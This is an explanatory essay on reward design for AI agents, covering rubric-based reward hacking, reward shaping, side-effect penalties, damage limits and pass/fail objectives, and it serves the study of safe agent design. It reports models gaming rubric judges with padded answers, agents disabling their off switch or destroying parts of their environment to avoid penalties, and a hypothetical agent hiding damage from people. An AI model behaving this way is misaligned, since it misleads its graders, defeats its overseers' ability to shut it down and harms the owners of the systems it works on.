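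In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the decisions of the judge that graded its answers. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the model had newly earned credit for early in medical training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the rate in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, in about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the judge had given credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements.

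Bad checkers are a problem for pass/fail rewards too. But Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that better judging didn't remove. They compared a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

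The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria of this kind, and only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points across criteria. If each criterion has a fixed value, a model can skip a difficult one and make up the points with easy ones. Reminding a patient to drink water may earn as much as recognising an emergency. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with this kind of reward. They measured coverage, the score on detailed rubrics of the usual kind, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that doctors wrote and that were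 not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. An AI judge scored both.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole checklist as one all-or-nothing group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding the name of a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

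The last two rows of the table bring back some pass/fail scoring. A group of criteria earns credit only if the answer meets all of them, so meeting easy criteria no longer makes up for a serious omission within the group. Suppose a group has four criteria, and the model meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then earns an eighth of the group's weight on average, compared with the whole weight if the model always meets the other three.

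This doesn't show that all-or-nothing scoring is better than grading, because the two did about equally well when each group of criteria was rewritten as a single description with a warning about what would void it. Appropriateness was 36.8 with all-or-nothing scores and 36.3 with four grades. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score reached 36.7. The improvement came from judging criteria together instead of scoring each one separately. Treating the whole checklist as one test also had a familiar problem. About two-thirds of the groups of answers got identical rewards, which left GRPO nothing to compare.

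Summing the points doesn't fully explain the damage. When the checklist was treated as a single test, with no points to add up, appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Gaps in the rubrics, the cause that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise, may account for some of the rest. The damage also depends on the subject. Under the summed reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue on a common set of questions, but it rose by 16 points in writing. Partial credit can work well when earning points requires much the same thing as doing a good job.

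Other repairs change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes an existing method, Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model doesn't always train against the same rubric.

### Bonuses that leave the best plan unchanged

In a 1999 paper on reward shaping, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without giving an agent a reason to go in circles. One of their examples was a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for getting closer to its destination and received no penalty for moving away.

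Their solution is to give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in it. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* earns a bonus of

*γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 1 and the potential is the share of the database that the agent has moved. Going from 40% to 50% earns 0.1, and undoing that work costs 0.1. A circle that returns to its starting point earns exactly nothing, so the cyclist has no reason to ride in one. A boat with a bonus for its position along the course would have no reason to stay in the lagoon either.

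Over a whole run, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. If the potential is 0 whenever a run ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change that number, so every plan gets the same total bonus and the order of the plans doesn't change. The sum is the same with discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus that depends only on states and actions will change the best behaviour in some possible environment.

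Such bonuses can speed up learning a great deal, because the agent finds out early which steps lead towards the goal. But they can't prevent reckless gambles or side effects, because the agent has to give the bonuses back at the end. In the migration, an agent that stops halfway gives back the 0.5 it has earned, and an agent that finishes gives back 1. The scores of the three plans therefore don't change, and the careful plan still comes last.

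The designer could instead let the agent keep the credit. A success would then be worth 2, a safe stop 0.5 and a destroyed database 0, so the careful plan would score 1.40 and the reckless plan 1.30. The careful plan would beat the reckless one only because a safe stop now counts for more than a destroyed database. The destructive plan would still score highest, at 1.55, because no part of the bonus depends on the backups.

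Shaping also does not help a training method that uses only each attempt's total reward. All of GRPO's attempts at a problem start from the same state, so they get the same total bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. GRPO can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt only if the near miss ends with a higher total reward, which changes the objective.

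## Can penalties for side effects repair the objective?

A penalty for side effects gives an agent a reason to prefer a clean success to a destructive one. If the penalty grows with the damage, the agent also has a reason to prefer a harmless failure to a catastrophe. But damage is hard to measure. General measures, which aim to cover harms that nobody listed, have worked mainly in small simulated worlds. Penalties for specific acts have made a language model less harmful in experiments, but they cover only the acts that somebody thought to forbid.

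### The trade that a penalty sets

A penalised objective scores each run as

task success − *w* × *d*.

The score is task success (1 or 0) minus *w* × *d*, where *d* is the amount of damage and *w* is the weight, or the penalty per unit of damage. An agent that maximises its average score will do extra damage whenever *w* times that extra damage is less than the resulting increase in its probability of success.

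Suppose the database's owner counts deleted backups as one unit of damage and a destroyed database as ten. The destructive plan deletes the backups in 70% of runs, so it does 0.7 units of damage on average. The reckless plan does 3.5 units on average, and the careful plan does none.

| Weight | Destructive plan | Reckless plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
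| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

The destructive plan is ten percentage points more likely to succeed than the careful plan but does 0.7 units more damage, so the careful plan scores higher once the penalty weight exceeds 1/7. At a weight of 0.2, the objective ranks all three plans as the owner does.

A success is worth at most 1 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent will never choose an act that is certain to incur a penalty greater than 1. No fixed penalty can rule out an act this way when the task reward is unlimited. A broom that earns a point per bucket would flood the workshop despite a penalty of 50 if the flood let it pour 51 more buckets. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, therefore recommends limiting the task reward but not the penalty.

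A penalty must be much larger to stop the agent from risking damage than to stop it from taking an action that is certain to cause it. The penalty for destroying the database must exceed 100 for the agent to refuse even a 1% chance of destroying it, however much taking that risk would raise its chance of success.

### Compared with what?

An agent can't do anything useful without changing something, so a general measure of impact needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the actual one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

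The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the starting state. The world also changes on its own, so an agent penalized for every change has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make it impossible to return to the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the customer's meal alone, but it can undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for leaving it intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

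The stepwise baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent pays once for moving the vase, and afterwards leaving it alone costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' main measure gave these results:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase safe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes |
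| Never acting | yes | no |
| Stepwise | yes | yes |

They tried eight weights for each combination and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

The stepwise baseline has to include predictions of delayed effects, or an agent could put a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when it breaks later. The baseline also never penalizes doing nothing, even when doing nothing is dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, give the example of a self-driving car that stops steering because that counts as the least disruptive choice. Similarly, if a script that the agent started earlier is about to destroy the database, the agent is not penalized for letting it run, and stopping it may count as a change.

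A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a 2021 blog post by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. For a car, the baseline would then be a human driver instead of no driver. The stepwise baseline remains in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which penalizes only harmful changes.

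### From one broken vase to a hundred

The agent also needs a way to measure how far the world has moved from the baseline. An early approach used a pass/fail test, based only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. If it can't, the penalty is 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every route to the goal involved an irreversible push of a box. An agent with this measure pushed the box permanently into a corner, because a less damaging push carried the same penalty.

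Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every possible state *s* and asks how much harder the agent has made it to reach. If *R*₀(*s*) is how easily the agent could reach *s* from the baseline, *R*₁(*s*) is how easily it can reach *s* now, and there are *N* states, the charge is

(1/*N*) × the sum of max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*₁(*s*), 0).

Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility, uses goals instead of states. It takes a set of other goals the agent might have had, works out how well the agent could achieve each one, and penalizes the average size of the change in that ability, whether an increase or a decrease.

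Suppose a room contains 100 vases, nothing else can change, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Each vase it breaks halves the number of arrangements it can still reach. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, and give attainable utility one goal for each vase, which is to keep that vase whole, the charges are:

| Vases broken | Can't get back to baseline | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
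|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 | 1 |

Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from two. But once ten vases are broken, breaking the other ninety adds only about 0.001 to the total penalty, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to stop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help.

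Attainable utility does well here because the goals match what the owner cares about. Turner and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't require knowing what the owner cares about, so they generated goals at random. In one of their grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with any goal that needs a clean floor, so protecting the ability to pursue random goals often protects the owner's goal too.

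These penalties apply to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, because an agent penalized only for losses could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on makes those goals easier to achieve. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the never-acting baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch under both measures, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for making things better.

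### The SafeLife experiments

SafeLife is a larger test based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid contains fragile green patterns that are worth no points, and researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs these patterns.

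Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents without a penalty. Side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as the agents learned to concentrate on the task. After that, they became better at the task but no safer. The researchers then penalized the agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A weight of 1 gave the best compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage, and at higher weights they tended to do nothing. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random. There, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy the spawners to keep the grid unchanged.

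*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the attainable utility penalty in SafeLife with a single extra goal. The goal came from a small neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number, so nobody had told the agent to protect green cells. The table compares the results with those of the same training method without the penalty.

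| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns, easy levels | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, crowded levels | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

A penalty can't raise the best possible task score, but it can help an agent learn, which may explain the gains in reward. The method also needed careful tuning. Turner and colleagues increased the penalty's weight gradually, because an agent penalized heavily before it has learned the task does nothing. At the highest weights they tried, the agent stopped moving. To their surprise, four or eight extra goals worked worse than one. They also tested the agents on the training levels, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew.

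Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged the early results of side-effect penalties promising but found important problems unsolved. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described the penalties as limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings. An agent working on the internet can observe only a tiny part of what it affects.

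### Low impact by the wrong means

A more capable agent may find ways to keep measured impact low that no owner would want. Yudkowsky describes several in the talk on the cauldron that MIRI transcribed. Suppose the measure counts how many things the agent disturbs. An agent that learns about gravity discovers that moving its arm pulls very slightly on the Moon and everything else, so every action disturbs everything and gets the same penalty. Because equal penalties don't change how plans compare, the agent ranks them by success probability again.

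If the measure instead adds up how much the agent changes things compared with doing nothing, the same problem arises as in the rescued vase example. An agent asked to cure cancer has a reason to make sure the patient still dies, so that the death statistics stay the same.

Chaotic systems cause the opposite problem. If any small disturbance completely changes next year's weather, every molecule of air will end up somewhere else whatever the agent does. The agent might then rearrange the atmosphere as it likes without any extra penalty. Comparing averages over many possible futures, instead of single predictions, would help, because random movements would average out but the loss of the atmosphere would still show. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects in SafeLife this way, by comparing 1,000 states from a world with the agent and 1,000 from a world without it. They use this measure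 only for testing, because it takes a lot of computation and an agent trained on it might learn to avoid only the harms it covers.

Yudkowsky also suggests that an agent might hide the damage it does, which would be an easier way to avoid the penalty than doing no damage if the measure relies on what people can see.

In experiments, agents penalized for side effects most often fail by doing nothing. This happens in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, where reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, so the agent can't pursue any of its other goals afterward. The measure counts this as an impact of 1, so finishing the task scores 1 − *w*, where *w* is the penalty's weight. If *w* is above 1, the agent never finishes.

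The same thing can happen in the migration if the measure counts the migration itself as damage. Suppose it adds *m* units of damage to each of the three plans. Their order stays the same, but the careful plan now beats doing nothing only if *w* × *m* is less than 0.60. It still needs a weight above 1/7 to beat the destructive plan. If *m* is 0.4, any weight between about 0.14 and 1.5 works. If *m* is above 4.2, no weight works, and the agent either deletes the backups or does nothing. A measure that counts changed files could easily have this problem, because a migration changes every file in the database.

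### Penalties for language models

Developers of language-model agents can penalise particular acts that a program can recognise, instead of measuring impact in general. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, keep the pass/fail reward for the task and add a penalty whenever the agent breaks a rule, for example by running a destructive command or acting before a required check. They also give the agent credit for taking required steps, and start by showing it a few examples of good behaviour.

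In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained only on success broke a rule in nearly every run. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. Li and Shi also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The penalty cut harmful acts from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The model completed 9.7% of the tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise. Its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per run, so it wasn't simply doing less. But the model rarely succeeded even without the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success.

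The penalty also gives GRPO a training signal when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts fail and one of them deletes files. If the reward is task success minus the penalty, the three harmless failures each get a signal of +0.58 and the destructive one gets −1.73. These values are the same whether the penalty is 0.01 or 100, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The size of the penalty therefore affects the trade-off between task success and side effects only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail.

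The easiest way to avoid a penalty is to stop acting. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only a penalty for errors, a larger model learning to prove theorems almost stopped succeeding in all three training runs. In an airline test, a general rule about confirming before acting had a similar effect even though success was still rewarded, because the agent could obey the rule by never taking the risky actions the task required.

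Penalties can also overwhelm the reward by adding up. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model that was penalized separately for repetition, lack of variety and other faults. Together the penalties could outweigh the reward for a good answer, and the model started copying its prompt instead. The researchers cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommended that the total not exceed half the usual reward. That limit makes sense for faults a model can hardly avoid while it is learning, but a penalty that small could never rule out destroying a database. The penalty for a disaster can be much larger without discouraging ordinary work, if the agent can do that work without risking the disaster.

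Li and Shi found that their penalties depended on detecting violations reliably. They replaced the program that checked for violations with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. The model caught every violation but also flagged some acts that broke no rule. Models trained this way broke more than twice as many rules as models trained with the program's verdicts, and completed no tasks.

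Researchers can also measure how much weight a finished model seems to give to side effects. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows an agent an animal in its path and the price of avoiding it. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so the price a model will pay to avoid harm depends on what it would otherwise harm.

### "Done, and no damage"

An owner can avoid choosing a weight by redefining success as "the task is done and nothing is damaged". This definition is easy to check if the owner can list the damage, and it separates clean successes from destructive ones.

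But the objective is still pass/fail, so it ranks the reckless migration plan above the careful one. It also ignores the size of the damage. Suppose two plans are otherwise certain to work, but one has a 2% chance of deleting one backup and the other has a 1% chance of deleting all twenty. The agent prefers the second because it passes 99% of the time instead of 98%, even though it deletes ten times as many backups on average. Once it has deleted one backup, the agent also has no reason to avoid deleting the rest.

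The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria described this problem in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He argued that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when they gain more from it. The economist George Stigler called the missing incentive "marginal deterrence" in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). For example, if a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, the punishment doesn't deter him from stealing $5,000 instead.

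There is a limit to how harshly courts can punish, so they have to punish small crimes lightly to leave room for harsher sentences for worse ones. Penalties in an objective have no such limit. If the objective subtracts 2 for each deleted backup, the agent won't knowingly delete even one to complete the migration. If it deletes one by accident, that penalty stays the same whatever it does next, but deleting another would subtract 2 more.

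The owner could instead add a second pass/fail goal that takes over after a breach, such as "delete no more backups". But that goal fails at the next deletion, so protecting all twenty backups would take a series of twenty goals, which together amount to a graded objective.

### Limits on expected damage

Another way to avoid choosing a penalty weight is to limit the damage. The agent maximises its probability of success while keeping its average damage below a given amount. In the migration, the destructive plan does 0.7 units of damage on average, so any lower limit rules out using that plan alone.

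The agent may still cause all the damage the limit allows. If the limit is 0.35 and the agent can choose at random, its best strategy is to toss a coin between the careful plan and the destructive one, which gives it a 65% chance of success and an average of 0.35 units of damage. A weight above 1/7 would prevent this because the careful plan would always score higher. It makes sense to use a limit when the owner knows how much damage is tolerable, and a weight when the owner knows what a success is worth.

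A limit on how often damage happens has the same weakness as Value-at-Risk, because it doesn't restrict how bad each case can be. A limit on average damage takes severity into account but still allows a tiny chance of an enormous loss. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty's weight during use, raising it after violations and lowering it after safe actions, to keep the average violation rate close to a target.

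Some designs rank safety and the task by priority instead of trading one off against the other. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a limit on harm first and lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. It contrasts this with an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as an allowed loss of performance permits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also ranks low impact above the task. It uses attainable utility to measure impact and a bounded reward for the task.

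In the migration, the choice of plan depends on whether the agent puts the task or avoiding harm first. An agent that puts the task first and may give up at most nine percentage points of success can't choose the careful plan, which is ten points below the best. An agent that puts avoiding harm first chooses the careful plan under any limit on harm that excludes both the other two plans and random mixtures of them.

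### Charging for what the user didn't authorise

A general impact measure can discourage useful work because it penalises changes the user wants. The alternative is to penalise only changes the user hasn't authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a list of authorised changes to test agents, and a developer could use the same kind of list to set a penalty. The migration would then incur no penalty, so a high penalty weight wouldn't stop the agent from doing it. The developer also wouldn't need to predict what would have happened without the agent, because the program checks what the agent did.

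Other systems block dangerous actions instead of penalizing them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each use of a tool only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Blocking works even on an agent whose only objective is success, but it doesn't teach the agent to be careful where nothing is blocked.

Someone still has to write the rules, but labels on the tools can reduce that work. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are advisory. In one set of Li and Shi's experiments, agents trained almost as efficiently with three general rules, based on similar labels and on error messages, as with rules handwritten for the task.

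If every breach carries the same penalty, an agent that has to commit one will choose whichever helps the task most, however harmful it is. The developer could set larger penalties for changes that outsiders can see or that nobody can undo. If the penalty also covers changes made by scripts the agent has started, it grows with each additional record a faulty script destroys, so the agent has a reason to stop the script even after the migration has failed.

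## When is it right to sort outcomes into pass and fail?

A pass/fail objective is right when outcomes fall into two groups, with little difference in value inside each. Even when they don't, it can be better than a scale that nobody can check or agree on. Much of the harm from pass/fail objectives comes from treating the pass mark as certain. An agent that accounts for uncertainty about the mark behaves exactly like an agent with a graded objective. The same issues arise in a debate about whether people who care about the distant future should simply try to avoid catastrophe.

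### The case for a pass mark

A test with two results is easy to automate and audit. A computer can check a proof line by line or run a program against its tests, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check. Grading quality usually takes a judge, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Automatic checks make mistakes too, but a fixed check makes the same ones every time, so people can find and fix them.

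With a pass mark, people also don't have to agree on how bad each failure is. Suppose one manager values a migration with deleted backups at 10 and another at −200. They may never agree on a grade, but they can easily agree that the job isn't done until the new server holds every record and the backups are still there. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) suggests that organisations rely on targets because targets are often easier to set and monitor. Pass/fail scoring also gives no partial credit, so an agent can't keep collecting it as the boat in *CoastRunners* did by circling a lagoon.

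For some tasks, partial success is useless. A key with one wrong notch doesn't open the door, and a proof with a false step that nobody can fix proves nothing. Scoring such a key at 80% would record a difference that doesn't matter to someone locked out. But the owner also cares about damage. A locksmith can open the door by drilling out the lock, or can fail and snap a key off inside, leaving the owner worse off than before. Pass/fail suits the task only if such damage is small or the test covers it.

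How small does it have to be? Put the best success at 1 and the worst failure at 0. Suppose every success is worth at least 1 − *ε* and every failure at most *δ*. If the agent picks the plan with the highest success probability *p*, that plan is worth at least *p*(1 − *ε*). No other plan can be worth more than *p* + (1 − *p*)*δ*. The agent therefore gives up at most

*pε* + (1 − *p*)*δ*,

which is never more than the larger of *ε* and *δ*. An agent searching for a proof on an isolated computer might have successes that differ by 2% in value and failures that differ by 1%, so the pass/fail objective costs its owner at most 2%.

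In the database migration, a safe stop is worth 550 more than a destroyed database, so by the same calculation the owner could lose up to 550. The owner could reduce that loss by having the agent work on a disposable copy, with the original database and backups out of its reach. The worst failure is then worth 0 instead of −500, and the most the owner can lose falls to 50, the value of a half-finished job.

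### A target nobody is sure of

Pass/fail and graded objectives are equivalent in one sense. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) proved in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that maximising a bounded utility is the same as maximising the chance of beating an uncertain target.

Take someone who prefers more money to less and whose utility has a lowest and a highest value. Rescale the utility *U* to run from 0 to 1. It never falls as the sum of money *x* rises. Statisticians describe a random number with exactly this kind of function, which gives the probability that the number is at most *x*. So *U*(*x*) can stand for the probability that a random target *V* is at most *x*, or in other words that *x* is enough to pass. Averaging a pass/fail score over the possible positions of the target gives back the graded utility in one line:

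1 × Pr(*V* ≤ *x*) + 0 × Pr(*V* > *x*) = *U*(*x*).

If the pass mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an outcome of 80 has an 80% chance of passing, so its utility is 0.8. The expected utility of a risky plan is its overall chance of passing, as long as the pass mark doesn't depend on how the plan turns out.

The method works for any outcomes that a person can rank, not just sums of money. Rescaled, the database owner's values are 0 for a destroyed database, 0.833 for no change, 0.85 for a success with the backups deleted, 0.917 for a safe stop and 1 for a clean success. An owner with these values acts like someone who is unsure which outcomes are good enough. The gap between each value and the next is the probability of one position of the line:

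| Worst outcome that passes | Chance the line is here | Careful plan passes | Destructive plan passes | Reckless plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Success, backups deleted | 1.7% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Safe stop | 6.7% | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Clean success | 8.3% | 60% | 0% | 65% |
| Average | | 96.7% | 87% | 65% |

The reckless plan is better only if anything short of a clean success counts as failure. An agent certain that this is the right cutoff would choose that plan and risk the database, while an agent that gives the cutoff an 8.3% chance of being right would choose the careful plan.

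A pass/fail objective can go wrong because the designer treats an uncertain threshold as certain, or because the quantity it measures leaves out something that matters. Allowing for uncertainty about the threshold fixes only the first fault. It wouldn't have saved the backups if the objective measured only whether the database had moved.

The shortfall scores that Foster, Greer and Thorbecke designed for poverty fit the same pattern. Squaring the shortfall is equivalent to drawing two pass marks at random between 0 and 100 and using the lower one. An outcome of 80 fails only if both marks are above 80, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a single mark. This is why squaring makes an agent more willing to settle for a sure 80. In these terms, a cautious agent believes the pass mark is probably low, so a modest result is very likely to be enough and there is little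 to gain by risking it.

If people think the target is probably close to what they have now, they will be cautious above that point and gamble below it, as in prospect theory. Both tendencies weaken as people become less certain where the target is. Suppose the target follows a bell curve centred on 100, and an agent can have 80 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. With a standard deviation of 20, the sure 80 passes 16% of the time and the coin toss 25%. With a standard deviation of 40, the sure 80 passes 31% of the time and the coin toss still 25%. Bordley and LiCalzi note that people usually know less about their future needs than their present ones, so someone who expects to fall short has less reason to gamble for a distant target than for a near one.

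Castagnoli and Li Calzi also show that the result holds when the probabilities are a person's own judgements, and that nobody could tell from such a person's choices whether they were maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting a target. The two researchers offer several accounts of what the target might be in real life, but admit that they find none fully convincing. The equivalence is mathematical and holds whatever people have in mind when they choose.

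Thinking about targets may still make it easier for a group to agree. In one of Bordley and LiCalzi's examples, three executives estimate the lowest acceptable profit. The first puts it between 8% and 12%, the second between 9% and 11%, and the third between 10% and 14%. If each thinks every level in their range is equally likely, they give a profit of 11% a 75%, 100% and 25% chance of being enough, which averages 67%. A profit of 10% averages 33%, and a profit of 12% averages 83%. This gives the group a graded objective without anyone having to say how much better one profit is than another. The executives can instead argue about evidence, such as why a profit of 8% might or might not be enough. Bordley and LiCalzi didn't test whether real groups find this easier. The method also works only if the executives share a goal, because people with different goals will disagree about more than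 the evidence.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The condition that the target must not depend on the outcome matters in practice. Suppose an investor needs a return of 8% if inflation is high and 2% if it is low, and each is equally likely. One fund returns 10% when inflation is high and 3% when it is low. Another does the reverse. An expected-utility calculation based only on returns rates the funds equally, because both have the same chance of each return. But the first fund always meets the investor's target, and the second meets it only half the time. The investor could restore the equivalence between the target approach and expected utility by measuring returns after inflation.

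*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility over several features can't always be replaced with a target for each feature. The simplest replacement requires an outcome to meet every target, which doesn't suit, for example, a company that needs only one of two copies of its data. The table for the migration avoids this problem by ranking whole outcomes instead of setting separate targets for the database and the backups, but the owner still has to compare a lost backup with a half-finished migration.

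The result also requires the utility to be bounded above and below. If failures can get worse without limit, the utility has no lowest value to set to 0, so no uncertain target can replace it.

A fixed threshold makes sense when people know exactly what is good enough. A key has to fit a lock of a definite shape, and a government contractor often has to meet an exact specification. Most commercial firms have to guess what their customers will accept, so Bordley and LiCalzi propose treating the target as uncertain.

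### Maxipok

Nick Bostrom has proposed a pass/fail rule for the future of civilisation. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become. Any future without such a catastrophe is an "OK outcome". His rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome when acting for the good of all.

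In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against making existential risk reduction the only priority. They imagine a time when small terrorist groups could build weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If extinction is worth 0 and a normal future is worth 1, the future is worth 0.99 on average without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who follows Maxipok would still choose the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

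MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if people take the action, and *k* the average value of the future if they do avoid it. Let *p*₀ and *k*₀ be the same quantities if they don't act. Counting catastrophe as 0, the action changes the expected value of the future by

(*p* − *p*₀)·*k*₀ + *p*·(*k* − *k*₀).

The first term comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving future better or worse. For the world government, the terms are +0.01 and −0.05. Someone who follows Maxipok counts only the first term. To test the rule fairly, MacAskill and Assadi consider a version that allows for small mistakes. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most, an action that achieves, say, 90% of the best possible overall gain also achieves at least 88% of the best possible gain from reducing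 the risk of catastrophe.

Sorting futures into pass and fail would be right if they cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do can produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. The same condition makes a pass/fail objective safe for a proof, but here the clusters have to be extremely tight. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point adds only 0.001 to the expected value of the future, while improving every surviving future by 1% adds nearly ten times as much.

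### Do futures come in two kinds?

Futures might cluster because any society good enough to survive keeps improving until it is close to ideal. Bostrom has suggested something like this. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator whom nobody can remove. The dictator might learn what is good but not care about it, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

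Wealth could lead people to spend more on doing good, because they run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the dollars they spend on themselves, plus a thousandth of the dollars they spend on doing good. To maximize it, someone with a million dollars would spend $1,000 on themselves and give away the other 99.9%. But some selfish wants don't run out. A collector may always want more, and two people who each want to be the richest in the world can't both be satisfied. Even generous people may be wrong about what is good and spend their fortunes on temples.

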